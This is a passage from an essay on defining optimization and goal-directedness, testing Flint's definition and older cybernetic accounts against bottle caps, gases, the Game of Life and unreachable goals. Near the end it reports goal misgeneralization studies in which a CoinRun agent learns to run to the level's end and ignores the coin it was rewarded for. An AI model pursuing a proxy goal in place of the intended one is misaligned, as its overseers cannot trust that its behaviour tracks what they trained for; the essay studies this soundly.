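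The same commenter imagined a cap that lets molecules in but not out. Every stray molecule would sooner or later hit the cap and end up in the bottle, which would make the bottle an optimizing system. Flint can accept this. In reply to someone else, he accepted as an optimizing system a container engineered to evaporate water poured anywhere into it and condense it in the middle. But a simple flap would not work as a one-way cap, because a flap light enough for a single molecule to push open would jitter with its own heat and let as many molecules out as in. To work, it would need a power supply or something to keep it colder than the gas, which would make it a pump.

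### What the size clause excludes

Another commenter objected that the clause needlessly rules out goals of keeping things as they are. The commenter's example is a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, and which stops caring about the chess set once someone has disturbed it. The AI might lock the door, catch a falling lamp or talk a visitor out of playing. Because it never restores the position, the target set equals the basin, and the AI scores 0 bits, like the cap and a rock on a beach.

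A child might instead let the cat knock the pieces over twice a day and set them up again each time. The pieces can land in an enormous number of arrangements and the child returns them to one, so the child and the chess set form an optimizing system worth many bits. Under Flint's clause, repair counts as optimization but prevention does not, even when prevention takes more skill.

One way to give the AI a score above 0 is to include intruders in the configuration space. Suppose an intruder can be at one of eight places around the table, or absent, and the AI always gets the intruder to leave. The system then moves from nine possible states to one, which is worth log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. But those bits measure only the removal of intruders, and the chess position the AI is guarding contributes none of them. A guard who only stood in the intruder's way all day would still score 0.

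The commenter preferred to replace the target set with a utility function, which ranks states by how good they are. But then the bottle cap counts as an optimizer again, since a capped bottle of water stays at the top of any ranking that puts "water inside" first. Others in the discussion pointed out that a utility function that values all states equally should correspond to no optimization, and that one that ranks states by their disorder would make every physical system an optimizer.

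### Barriers and guards

The cap and the chess-guarding AI both keep something as it is, but in different ways. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the main cybernetic writers, described the difference in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A tortoise's shell is a passive block that reduces many kinds of blows and bites to almost nothing. A fencer without armour relies on skilled counter-action, using information about the coming thrust to prepare and make a parry that fits it. Ashby counted both as ways of protecting what matters to an organism from disturbance.

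Directive correlation, Sommerhoff's condition that response and circumstance must match, distinguishes them. Suppose an intruder sets out for the chess table from the left or the right, and the AI can send a robot to block either side. The outcome G is that the pieces are undisturbed a minute later. The earlier variable C is the side from which the intruder sets out, the circumstance E is the side on which the intruder arrives, and the response R is the side the robot blocks. The pieces are safe if the robot blocks the side on which the intruder arrives, and end up on the floor if it blocks the other. Since only matched pairs bring about G, the condition holds.

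For the cap, let C be the direction someone knocks the bottle over and E the direction the water surges. The cap sits in the same place whichever way the bottle falls. All four combinations of response and circumstance keep the water in, so there is no directive correlation, as with the bolted-down gun. Both systems score 0 bits, but the old condition distinguishes them.

Treating the cap's force on the water as its response doesn't work either, because that force fails the independence condition, as the plain marble did. The force always matches the water's push, but only because two bodies always push on each other with equal force. A cap that receives a push of 10 newtons can't return one of 5, and extra apparatus won't change that. The robot, by contrast, can block the left while the intruder comes from the right.

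A check valve is a harder case. It is a hinged flap in a pipe that opens when water pushes forward and shuts when water pushes back. If G is that water can flow forward but not backward, the flap must be open in one case and shut in the other. The wrong pairings are also possible, since someone could hold the flap. So the valve meets the definition of directive correlation, even though the flap has no more skill than a tortoise's shell and the water supplies all the energy that moves it. Directive correlation separates the cap from the guard, but it does not always separate Ashby's shell from his fencer.

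It does translate into Flint's vocabulary, because we can test for it using only states, dynamics and an outside change. Suppose the system stays in the target set when it runs from either of two different starting states. Partway through each run, we replace its response with the value it has in the other run. If the system then leaves the target set in both cases, its response was matched to its circumstances.

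Someone still has to say which variables make up the response, and Flint wants to avoid that division. He could require only that *some* suitable pair of variables exist. His tree, which bends its shoots toward the light, would still count, but so might a dull system if someone searched it for a pair that happens to fit. If he accepts that risk, the definition could include any system that either shrinks its range of states or holds its state by matched responses. The cap would fail both tests, the child would pass the first, and the chess-guarding AI would pass the second.

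A reader of Filan's essay suggested a simpler criterion. The reader's example was a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. It is obviously an optimizer, the reader argued, and it stays on in a much larger set of circumstances than an ordinary cap does, including hostile ones. This criterion uses robustness without requiring the target to be small. It ranks these two caps correctly because the superintelligent cap stays on in every circumstance where the ordinary one does, and in others too. But to compare two caps that fail in different circumstances, one would have to count the circumstances.

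### A gas that spreads out

The size clause is also supposed to exclude a second kind of system, for which the main difficulty is counting. The second law of thermodynamics implies that a closed system evolves toward maximum entropy, or disorder. From nearly any starting point, the universe will end up as a thin, uniform gas whatever we do. So the universe seems to be an optimizing system with disorder as its target.

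Flint argues in *The ground of optimization* that the universe is not an optimizing system, because its target set is too large. Almost every possible arrangement of the universe's particles is already at or near maximum disorder, and the exceptions are the rare arrangements that contain stars and galaxies. The target set therefore fills almost the whole basin. He adds that it may be more accurate to call the universe an extremely weak optimizing system.

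The same thing happens on a small scale in a box with 100 gas molecules. If they all start in the left half, they spread out, and after a while there are usually between 40 and 60 on the left. About 96 per cent of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign the molecules to the two halves fall in this range, so the target is worth −log₂ 0.965, about 0.05 bits. The gas also doesn't stay in this range, and is outside it about 4 per cent of the time.

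One commenter disagreed with Flint, arguing that a system is a *strong* optimizer if it gets nearly everything in its basin into its target. This confuses how reliably a system reaches its target with how much it has to do to get there. If a dartboard covers the whole wall, a dart thrown at the wall will reliably hit the board without being aimed.

Another commenter asked about a metal bar that is hot at one end and cold at the other. Heat flows along the bar until the temperature is even, and this happens from any starting distribution that doesn't vaporize the metal. Uniform temperature looks like a very small target. The commenter concluded that any closed physical system is trivially an optimizing system toward higher entropy.

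Flint and this commenter count different things. Suppose the bar is insulated and its average temperature is 50°C, so that its left half can be anywhere from 0 to 100°C and the right half makes up the difference. If we count whole degrees, the left half has 101 possible temperatures, and 3 of them (49, 50 and 51) are within a degree of uniform, which gives log₂(101/3), or about 5.1 bits. But if we count the ways the bar's atoms can share the heat, practically all of them leave both halves within a degree of 50°C, which gives about 0 bits. We can count the gas in both ways too. There are 101 possible totals on the left, from 0 to 100, and 21 of them lie between 40 and 60.

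| System and target | Bits, counting every arrangement | Bits, counting totals or temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 molecules, 40 to 60 on the left | 0.05 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 molecules, 4,000 to 6,000 on the left | 0.00 | 2.3 |
| Metal bar, halves within a degree of the average | 0.00 | 5.1 |

The gap does not close as the gas gets larger. With 10,000 molecules, the gas is almost certain to be in the target at any given moment, but being there still scores 2.3 bits by the second count.

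### Which count to use

Physicists have good reason to count every arrangement, because the laws of motion never carry two different states of a closed system into the same state. A thousand starting states become a thousand different states later. No other way of counting keeps the total fixed as the system evolves.

That reason is awkward for Flint's definition. If every state in a basin ended up in the target set, the target set would have to be at least as large as the basin. A commenter made this objection to the whole definition, writing that in the physical world "there are literally zero closed systems with this property". Their example was a mushroom growing from spores in a sealed container. The grown mushroom looks like a highly special arrangement, but its growth has released heat, and the warm contents can be arranged in vastly more ways than the contents at the start.

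Flint's tree has the same problem, since he places it in a sealed region of space. He says its target set is tiny because full-grown trees make up very few of the possible arrangements of the same atoms, most of which are a haze of gas. But the basin includes only arrangements with a viable tree or seed, so it excludes the gas. If we count states within the basin as Flint did for the universe, those with a full-grown tree and the heat from its growth outnumber all the earlier ones. By that standard, the tree is also an extremely weak optimizing system, and so is the marble, whose lost energy has gone into the vibrations of the bowl.

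Flint partly accepts this. In a reply, he agreed that the ball rolling downhill and the billiard balls coming to rest are increases in entropy if one considers the full system. He also admits in his essay that in a sense there are no optimizing systems, because any sealed chamber eventually runs out of power and decays to a uniform gas. He offers two refinements, which are to assume an outside power source and to require only that the system tend toward its target up to some time T. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, similarly uses ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread out over the whole space of states, to suggest that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory.

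The time limit doesn't help with the counting, because the number of states doesn't shrink before T either. An outside power source does help if the system can also get rid of heat, because the tree's own states can then become fewer while the surroundings absorb the disorder. But a hot metal bar in a cool room also gets rid of heat, and it settles at room temperature from many starting points. Counting states therefore excludes the tree along with the universe, and allowing for energy exchanged with the surroundings readmits the bar along with the tree. Flint can't exclude the bar simply because it increases disorder, since, as a commenter pointed out, humans and robots also increase disorder whenever they do any work.

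A stricter reading of the clause needs no counting. Flint sometimes asks for a *small* target set, but his main definition asks only that the basin be a larger set that includes the target. On that definition, it is enough for the basin to have at least one state outside the target. The bottle, the rock and the chess-guarding AI still fail, but the universe passes, because a universe with stars in it is in the basin and outside the target. To exclude the universe, Flint has to specify how small the target must be and how to measure its size.

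When the states form a continuum, there are infinitely many of them, so counting may not show that the target is smaller than the basin. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* gives the example of an algorithm that starts from any positive number and converges to a neighbourhood of the square root. The target neighbourhood contains as many numbers as the whole basin of positive numbers, yet the algorithm does seem to have optimized something.

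Measuring length instead of counting members gives an answer, but the answer depends on the scale. If the starting guess in Flint's program for the square root of two can be anywhere from 1/1,024 to 2, and the target is the interval from 1.41 to 1.42, the range of guesses is about 200 times as long as the target, or 7.6 bits. But computers store numbers more densely near zero. The usual format has as many numbers between 1/1,024 and 1/512 as between 1 and 2, and the range from 1/1,024 to 2 contains eleven such doublings. Counted in stored numbers, the range is about 1,100 times as large as the target, or 10.1 bits. Flint describes the basin as a set of representable numbers, so he should arguably use the second count, although his definition doesn't require it.

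Some comparisons don't depend on the scale. If the target shrinks to half its width, so that it runs from 1.41 to 1.415, both counts go up by exactly one bit. The claim that a program now gets twice as close therefore needs no scale, but "this program does 7.6 bits of optimization" means little without one.

### A board where cells die

Krakovna and Kumar's *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* applies Flint's terms to a simple world. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each live or dead, that all change together in steps. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, a dead cell with exactly three becomes live, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Krakovna and Kumar chose it because it is deterministic and has no built-in boundary between an agent and its surroundings, but is rich enough for goal-directed behaviour to emerge. They define robustness and retargetability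 for patterns on the board, and perturbations are other live cells. A pattern's robustness depends on the surroundings it is placed in and on the property that the board should end up with.

They match Flint's examples to well-known patterns:

- The bottle cap corresponds to a *block*, a two-by-two square of live cells that never changes. It is not an optimizing system.
- The satellite corresponds to a *glider*, a small pattern that travels diagonally across the board. It isn't one either.
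- The ball in a valley corresponds to an *eater*, a stable pattern that can absorb a glider. It is an optimizing system.

They exclude the cap for a different reason than Flint does. In the discussion of the study, they said that the cap would count if, like the eater, it were robust to collisions with other cells, such as a glider. So the block fails for lack of robustness, whatever the size of its target. The eater starts out intact, loses its shape for a few steps when the glider hits, and then recovers, with the glider gone. Because the glider is on the board, the basin includes boards with an eater and an approaching glider, and the target is a board with the eater alone. The eater scores bits for clearing the board, as the chess-guarding AI did when we counted the intruders.

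The Game of Life also avoids the trouble with entropy. Many different boards can turn into the same board at the next step, so a large set of states can end up in a smaller one with no heat to account for. The game is therefore convenient for testing the size clause, but it shows little about how the clause works for a sealed box of real atoms.

The dispute was about whether an empty board, on which every cell is dead, is an optimizing system. Krakovna and Kumar at first said it was. A commenter doubted this on Flint's own grounds, since there seem to be too many ways to be dead for death to be a small target. Krakovna and Kumar answered that the target was a single state, the empty board, and that the basin was all boards with no groups of more than three live cells. That basin is slightly too large, because three live cells in a row flip between horizontal and vertical forever. But a lone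 live cell dies at the next step. A 100-cell board has 101 states with at most one live cell, and all of them lead to the empty board, a reduction of 6.7 bits.

They then noticed that the same argument works for any finite pattern. A block with a lone live cell some distance away turns into just a block, so the block would be "robust" to stray cells too. They found this uninteresting and revised the study. The commenter accepted that every pattern would count, and proposed separating systems that have no causal contact. Two planets 20 light years away may be about to collide whatever people on Earth do. The universe as a whole is then an optimizing system for the collision, but nobody would credit the people with it. Likewise, a stray cell more than two cells away from a block dies before either can affect the other.

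The proposal correctly gives the block no credit for a death it had nothing to do with. The eater and the glider touch, so we can't separate them. But contact alone isn't enough to credit the eater, since a glider also touches a block that it hits and wrecks. We have to add that the glider would have flown on if the eater had not been there. This test compares what happens with and without the system, and Filan raised the bottle cap as an objection to tests of that kind.

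## A cat at an empty mouse hole: goals that do not exist or cannot be reached

Marbles and bottle caps pass tests meant for things with goals. A cat crouching at an empty mouse hole poses the opposite problem. Almost anyone would say the cat is trying to catch a mouse, but there is no mouse for its behaviour to be directed at, and it will not catch one however long it waits. Definitions that rely on the end a system reaches, or on the object it homes in on, seem to leave the cat without a purpose.

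The 1943 account is the most vulnerable to this objection. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that a system can reach its goal only if it receives signals from that goal at some time. A snake receives light reflected from a frog, but a cat at an empty hole receives no light from a mouse. They could answer that a mouse left its smell there yesterday, and that this counts as a signal. That answer doesn't work for a hole that no mouse has ever used, or for an example in *Teleology* in which scientists search for a chemical element that does not exist.

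### The exchange of 1950

The objection came out of three papers in one volume of *Philosophy of Science*. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Taylor noted that the 1943 paper defines a goal in terms of a "correlation" with another object or event, but uses that word only once and never explains it. He took it to mean that two things stand in some mutual relation. That reading makes the definition very loose, but it still doesn't cover the cat, because a relation needs two things and there is no mouse.

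Taylor also restated negative feedback more plainly. Negative feedback controls an object when the effects of the object's behaviour act back on it and oppose whatever it is doing. This version doesn't mention signals from a goal, so it fits a thermostat better than the original. A thermostat set to 20°C in a room at 17°C gets its signal from air at 17°C, even if nothing in the house is at 20°C. Feedback therefore doesn't require a goal-object, but without one the signals no longer determine what the goal is, so something else must.

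*Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* is Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply to Taylor. According to *Teleology*, they counted a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as purposeful. They also thought an observer could find a system's goal by placing the system in different situations and checking whether it adjusts its behaviour to reach the end the observer has in mind. They would not let the designer's intentions determine its goal, since somebody might build a weapon that hunts down people it was never meant to harm.

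This method works easily for a compass, because the needle always swings back to north when someone turns the case. But a cat at a permanently empty mouse hole never catches a mouse, so the observer has no successful trials. Rosenblueth and Wiener had also set the designer's intentions aside, so they couldn't say that a missile that always misses has the goal of hitting aircraft because its makers built it for that.

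*Teleology* traces the problem of missing goals to the rejoinder with which Taylor closed the exchange. His proposal there relied on desire and belief, and he took "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him. The proposal handles the cat easily: the cat wants a mouse and believes there is one in the hole, and neither state requires a mouse to be there. But because the proposal relies on wants and beliefs, it can't serve as a repair here.

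Israel Scheffler developed the problem of the missing goal-object in 1959, and in a 1963 book he discussed a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at a door that nobody opens. The dog and the cat pose problems for different theories. The dog can see and feel the door, so it arguably meets the requirement for signals. But the outcome never happens, which is a problem for Braithwaite, whose theory Lowell Nissen described as one of "trial and success". With the cat, both the object and the outcome are missing. Scheffler used the cat to ask why we should say that it is waiting for a mouse and not, for example, a bird, but the empty hole is a problem even without that question. Tugby asks what distinguishes a system that has a goal and never achieves it from a system that has no goal.

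### Empty and unreachable targets

In its original form, the objection doesn't apply to Flint's definition, because his targets are sets of configurations, and a configuration doesn't have to send out a signal. The set of kitchen arrangements in which the cat has a mouse in its jaws exists whether or not there is a mouse, just as the set of chess positions in which White has won exists before anybody plays a game.

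But Flint's definition also requires the system to evolve into its target set, and a kitchen with a cat and no mouse never will. So that kitchen is not an optimizing system for mouse-catching, though the same kitchen with a mouse in it may be one. This is odd if we are asking about the cat, which is the same in both cases. It is less odd for Flint, who ascribes optimization to the whole system, because adding a mouse changes the system.

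A computer program shows the difficulty more clearly, because we can inspect everything in it. Suppose a program searches by brute force for a fraction whose square is 2. It takes each denominator q in turn, tries every numerator p from 1 to 2q, and halts if p² = 2q². It will never halt, because no such fraction exists. If p/q were such a fraction in lowest terms, p² would be even, so p would be even, say p = 2r. Then 4r² = 2q², so q² = 2r², and q would be even too, so p/q would not be in lowest terms. The target set, the states in which the program has halted with a correct answer, is therefore empty.

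If we replace the 2 with 2.25, the program halts at 3/2. If someone overwrites the denominator with 7 partway through, it halts at 12/8 instead, whose square is also 2.25. The modified program meets Flint's definition and the original doesn't, at least for the target its programmer had in mind, even though the two run the same instructions and differ in a single stored number.

Worse, Flint's definition does give the first program a target. From any start, the program reaches denominators above a million, and if someone resets the denominator to 1, it gets there again. So it is an optimizing system for large denominators, just as the room with the jammed thermostat was one for 31°C. The size clause might exclude this target, since the target set contains all but a million of the infinitely many denominators. The program then does not count as optimizing for anything, although it keeps using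 memory and electricity for as long as it runs. If we want to pick out systems by "their potential to reshape the world", as Flint does, it seems strange to leave out one that works endlessly on an impossible task.

Gradient descent can also fail because the function has no minimum. For example, e^(−x) gets closer to 0 as x grows but has no lowest point. If a program runs gradient descent on it, as Flint does to compute the square root of two, with a starting guess of 0 and a step size of 1, the guesses run 0, 1, 1.37, 1.62, 1.82, 1.98. After a thousand steps the guess is about 6.9, and after a million about 13.8. The guesses grow ever more slowly but never settle, so there is no attractor.

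That is true of the mathematics, but Flint insists that we analyse the physical computer. The usual number format keeps about 16 significant digits, and once the guess passes 33.3 the next step is too small to change the stored value. Getting there takes roughly 280 trillion steps, or about three days at a billion steps per second. The guess then stops changing, and if someone sets it to 50 it stays at 50. So the machine does have a target set, which is every number above about 33.3. This is roughly half of the positive numbers that the format can hold, so by that count reaching it amounts to about 1 bit of optimization. Rounding errors determine this target far more than the function that the program is minimising.

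In one of Flint's examples, a person working to make money has an unbounded goal. He gave the target as the configurations in which the person's bank balance is high, but noted that there is no upper bound, "so there is no fixed point but rather a continuous gradient". A reader of his essay raised a clearer case, someone whose goal is to travel as fast as possible. Whatever speed they reach, they will try to go faster, so there is no set of states that we can call the target.

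### What the system would have done

The obvious repair is to look at what a system would do in other circumstances. The cat catches nothing, but it would have pounced if a mouse had appeared. Nagel sometimes wrote this way himself, saying that if the blood had contained more or less water, the kidneys or the muscles and skin would have changed their activity to compensate.

Braithwaite called the range of circumstances in which a behaviour attains its goal its *variancy*. Flint's basin of attraction is very close to this, provided the configurations include the system's surroundings. A basin already contains states that the system never occupies, so Flint's definition covers what would have happened from them without any addition.

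Critics of the older theories had several ways to make the counterfactual false without changing the goal. Nissen worried that what a system would do need not match its goal. *Teleology* illustrates this with a deep freeze outside the cave, so that the dog would feel the cold on its nose and stay in. Nissen described a person who means to unlock a door but would give up on seeing how strong the lock is. Tugby supposes that the cat's owner would offer it salmon just as the mouse emerged. In each case the goal is real, but the system would lose it in the conditions the counterfactual describes.

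Tugby points out that philosophers who study dispositions, such as fragility, later ran into the same problem. C. B. Martin described a live wire connected to a machine that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, yet no current would flow if a conductor touched it. David Lewis replied that we should hold the wire's relevant inner properties fixed for long enough to see what it would do. For the cat, this means asking what it would do if its state of mind stayed the same no matter what food its owner produced.

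This doesn't help with a bird of prey imagined by Douglas Ehring, which regularly misses the vital spot and only wounds its victims. Tugby develops the case by supposing that the prey cast unusual shadows, which disorient the bird. We can hold everything inside the bird fixed and it will still never kill, though killing is its goal. Andrew Woodfield had proposed a proviso in 1976, that the behaviour would have reached the goal if there had been no obstacles. But the list of obstacles would be endless, and if "obstacle" means whatever prevents the outcome, the proviso is trivial, because it amounts to the claim that the bird would kill unless something stopped it.

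Most of these objections do little harm to Flint's account. He needs the counterfactuals only to describe where the system goes, whereas the older theorists needed them to reveal the animal's actual goal. A kitchen where the cat is offered salmon lies outside the basin of attraction for mouse-catching. On his account, the bird and its habitat form an optimizing system for wounded prey. This correctly describes what happens to the prey, but not what the bird is after.

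We also need to ask what makes the counterfactuals true. *Teleology* raises this problem for Nagel, because if the dog would leave through an open door *because* it wants to get out, then the goal explains the counterfactual and can't be reduced to it. For a program, we can answer without mentioning goals, since the processor and the stored instructions determine what would happen from every state. For a dog, the answer presumably lies in its nervous system, although nobody can fill in the details. Tugby prefers to explore the idea that goal-directedness is an irreducible power, like the solubility of a sugar lump that is never put in water. This covers the cat well enough, but it is harder to see how it covers the search for a fraction. There the power would be a power to do something impossible, and the instructions already explain everything the program does.

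The counterfactual repair has two weaknesses that affect Flint's definition. The first is that it is too easy to satisfy. If a kitchen with no mouse counts as optimizing for mouse-catching because the arrival of a mouse would put it in the right basin, then a boulder on a ledge counts as optimizing for the valley floor because one shove would send it there. The cat would also count as seeking cream, since, as Scheffler noted, it would go for a bowl of cream if one appeared.

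The other weakness is that no change of circumstances would let the program succeed. We can imagine a mouse in the hole, but not a fraction whose square is 2. On the standard logic of counterfactuals, any conditional with an impossible "if" clause is true. It is therefore true that if there were such a fraction, the program would find it, and equally true that if there were such a fraction, the program would erase itself.

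### Ranking states instead of naming a target

Some readers of Flint's essay wanted him to replace the target set with an ordering of states from worse to better. One of them argued that he had not said what it means to evolve "towards" a target. Either the system must reach the target, or we need some measure of whether it is getting closer. The reader saw little point in separating targets from other configurations once all of them have been ranked.

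An ordering by speed suits the traveller who wants to go ever faster. A car with its accelerator pressed to the floor might reach 190 kilometres per hour on a level road, where air resistance balances the engine. It returns to 190 after a gust of wind, so on Flint's definition 190 is its target. A second car with its cruise control set to 190 behaves identically on the level. On a climb both slow down, perhaps to 160. On a descent the first speeds up to 205, while the second brakes and stays at 190. The ordering therefore describes the first car, and a target set describes the second. An observer can tell them apart by watching them on a descent, without asking what either driver wants.

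We can say this in Flint's vocabulary, because an ordering is equivalent to a nested series of target sets, such as balances above a thousand pounds, a million and a billion. Ignoring rounding, gradient descent on e^(−x) reaches the set "x is at least K" for every K and stays in it. It is an optimizing system for each of these sets, but there is no smallest one. A worker who stops at a million is different from one with no upper limit. If both have three million and someone takes a million from each, the first does nothing and the second starts earning it back.

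But mere drift also passes every threshold. A space probe coasting away from the solar system will exceed any distance we name, from a wide range of starting points and after most small pushes. If we rank states by distance, the probe counts as an optimizer, although it has no more tendency to correct its course than Flint's satellite had.

Flint requires a system to keep its tendency despite perturbations. This suggests a stricter condition for a system with an unbounded goal, which is that after a setback it should converge on the course it would otherwise have followed. The smooth version of the program, x′ = e^(−x), meets this condition. Its solution is x = ln(t + e^(x₀)), where x₀ is the starting point, so a run that starts at 0 reaches 4.6 at time 100. If someone then pushes it back to 0, it is 4.6 behind its undisturbed course. It is 0.69 behind after another 100 units of time, 0.095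 behind after 1,000 and 0.01 behind after 10,000. The gap shrinks towards zero even though x grows without limit. The probe fails the condition, because if someone sets it back by a kilometre without changing its speed, it stays a kilometre behind indefinitely. The condition refers only to states, dynamics and outside changes.

It excludes the probe but includes systems as passive as the marble, such as ice on a deep lake. In a steady frost, the ice insulates the water better as it thickens, so the square of its thickness grows at a roughly constant rate. If that rate is 100 square centimetres a day, the ice is 50 centimetres thick after 25 days. If someone then scrapes off 10 centimetres, the ice is 95.4 centimetres thick 75 days later instead of 100, so it has made up more than half the loss. On a ranking by thickness, the lake therefore recovers from setbacks in the required sense. The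 problem raised by systems with an equilibrium thus also arises for a system without one. As we saw, a ranking also readmits the bottle cap.

An ordering doesn't help much with the search for a fraction whose square is 2 either. A candidate either has a square of 2 or doesn't, so every state the brute-force program visits ranks equally low. A cleverer program might replace each fraction p/q with (p + 2q)/(p + q). Starting from 1/1, it gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29 and 99/70, and the square of 99/70 is about 2.0002. If we rank the fractions by their distance from the square root of two, each is better than the last. But if we rank them by the difference between p² and 2q², the program makes no progress, because the difference is exactly 1 every time: 9 and 8, 49 and 50, 289 and 288, and so on. Both rankings would put a true solution at the top, so the goal of finding one doesn't determine which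 ranking to use. Whether the program seems to improve therefore depends on which ranking the observer picks.

### A goal stored inside

Several philosophers in the cybernetic tradition answered the objection differently, by requiring the system to contain a representation of its goal. In the version that *Teleology* attributes to Frederick Adams, feedback compares the present state with an inner representation of the target, so no signal has to come from the target itself. A thermostat's representation is the position of its dial. The cat's is presumably in its brain, and can exist whether or not there is a mouse.

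The objection is that the dial doesn't represent anything to the thermostat. We read the dial, and the thermostat merely responds to it. Philosophers use the word *intentionality* for the way a thought is about something. A thought can be about something that doesn't exist, which is what the cat example requires. But intentionality is often taken as the mark of a mind, and *Teleology* doubts whether one can explain it without bringing in purposes again. That would be a serious problem for this tradition. Simon (1976), in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, observed that most writers on the subject, including Braithwaite, Nagel and Sommerhoff, had tried to show that teleological terms could be eliminated.

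A weaker notion of representation may be enough, however, and retargetability provides it. Suppose we change the stored number in the brute-force program and watch where it halts. With 2.25 it halts at 3/2, with 1.96 at 7/5, and with 2.0164 at 71/50. The rule is that the program halts at a fraction whose square is the stored number. When the stored number is 2, the same rule specifies a condition that no fraction meets. The rule therefore tells us what the program is looking for, even though no such fraction exists, and we found it using only the program's states, its dynamics and changes made from outside. Similarly, a gradient-descent program goes to 3 when we give it the function (x − 3)², and to 5 when we give it (x − 5)². If the rule is that it heads for the lowest point of whatever function we supply, then with e^(−x) it is seeking a lowest point that doesn't exist.

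Of the repairs for missing goals, this one transfers best to modern definitions of optimization. It requires a part that we can change and enough settings at which the system succeeds for us to infer a rule. A missile with its target fixed in its hardware has no such settings. A cat may have them, but we would have to know which changes in its brain would redirect its hunting. Strictly speaking, more than one rule will fit the successes, and these rules will give different answers for the failures. This is a version of the problem that Scheffler raised with his example of the cat and the bird.

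Definitions of optimization in AI alignment have also shifted toward what happens inside the system. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition correctly counts the brute-force program as an optimizer, since a system can search without ever finding anything. It also handles unbounded objectives. It excludes marbles, lakes and bottle caps, which don't search for anything, as well as trees, which Flint's definition includes.

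Both approaches have difficulty with an optimizer described by a reader of Flint's essay, which works out a function's slope symbolically and then solves for where the slope is zero. It doesn't make a series of guesses, so there is no path into a target set from a wider basin, and it doesn't compare candidates, so it is not obviously searching either. Given e^(−x), this program would find that −e^(−x) = 0 has no solution and could report at once that there is no minimum, whereas gradient descent would run for days before rounding stopped it.

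To apply a definition based on internal search, we must also be able to recognise an objective inside the system. This is easy when a programmer has written the test p² = 2q² on one line, but in a neural network, training has set millions of numbers and nobody wrote such a line. To find what the network represents as its goal, we would have to alter parts of its internal state and see whether its behaviour then moves towards a different outcome, as we did with the stored number.

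## An agent that runs past the coin: several goals that fit the same behaviour

Suppose a mouse does come out of the hole and the cat catches it. The behaviour now has a goal-object and reaches it. But Scheffler's question remains, because the older definitions still don't determine what the cat was waiting for. The cat would also have got cream if its owner had set down a bowl of it. Both outcomes pass Braithwaite's test, yet we would say the cat was waiting for a mouse and not for cream.

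Braithwaite might have answered that crouching at the hole doesn't help the cat get the cream, since it would get the cream wherever it sat. This rules out the cream as the cat's goal, but not the other results of catching the mouse. A cat that catches a mouse also gets a meal, leaves the hole empty and dirties its paws. Its crouching brings about all of these in the same circumstances, and the definition gives no way to pick one of them as the goal.

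### A coin at the end of every level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the natural guess about an agent's goal was wrong. The agent was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network so that it collects more reward. It played CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns any. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

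After training on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, the agent reliably reached the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for.

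They also trained agents on mixtures of levels. When only 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed the coin far less often in the test. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so they made the coin invisible to estimate how often this happens. Even the agent that had only seen coins at the end missed them less often than this baseline. That could mean that reaching the coin was a minor goal of the agent. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), suggests that a similar advantage of 3.63 per cent in a standard agent arose simply because the agent had learned not to die or get stuck.

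Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same result. When they spread the training coins evenly over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, the agent went on to collect coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* describes a different remedy. Its agent trained with the coin on the right, then kept learning in the altered levels without reward information, and reportedly learned to pursue the coin.

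In the original training levels, the coin was beside the wall at the far right, so a successful run reached the coin, the wall and the far right together. The agent's behaviour was plastic and persistent with respect to all three, as the cat's was with respect to the mouse and the meal. Anyone would have named the coin as its goal, because only the coin brought reward.

### Ten states and 511 targets

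Flint's definition has the same difficulty. Suppose that a system starting anywhere in a basin B ends up in a set A, and still does so after any perturbation that leaves it in B. Let T be any proper subset of B that contains A. The system also ends up in T, from the same starting points and after the same perturbations, and T is smaller than B. So T meets every clause of the definition.

If B has n states and A has k of them, we can put each of the other n − k states into T or leave it out. The definition forbids only putting them all in, so there are 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 possible targets. For example, a program that counts down from any digit to 0 and stops there has ten states and one fixed point, so it has 2⁹ − 1 = 511 possible targets, including {0}, {0, 7}, and every digit except 4.

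A countdown passes through 7 without staying there, so one could require that a system never leave its target once it has entered. This narrows the countdown's possible targets to nine: {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on up to {0, …, 8}. But a program that jumps from every digit straight to 0 never leaves any set containing 0, so all 511 of its possible targets remain.

The surplus targets matter because Flint's measures refer to a single target set. Changing the stored 2 to a 3 retargets the square-root program if its target set is {√2}. If we choose {√2, √3} instead, the program still reaches its target set after the same change, so the change counts toward its robustness and not its retargetability. Similarly, if a thermostat's target is any temperature between 15 and 25°C, turning the dial from 20 to 23 doesn't retarget it.

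The older accounts allow an end to be broadened in the same way. If a falcon's flight is plastic with respect to catching prey, it is also plastic with respect to the broader end of catching prey or landing on a fence. Sommerhoff's directive correlation does better, because it requires mismatched pairs of response and circumstance to fail. In his anti-aircraft gun example, the smallest mismatch puts the shell 100 metres from the aircraft. If the outcome were "bursts within 100 metres", some mismatched pairs would succeed and there would be no directive correlation. In Flint's terms, the target must exclude the states to which mismatched responses lead. This sets an upper limit on the target but doesn't single out one of the smaller targets, since "within 20 metres" and "within 90 metres" both qualify.

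### The smallest set

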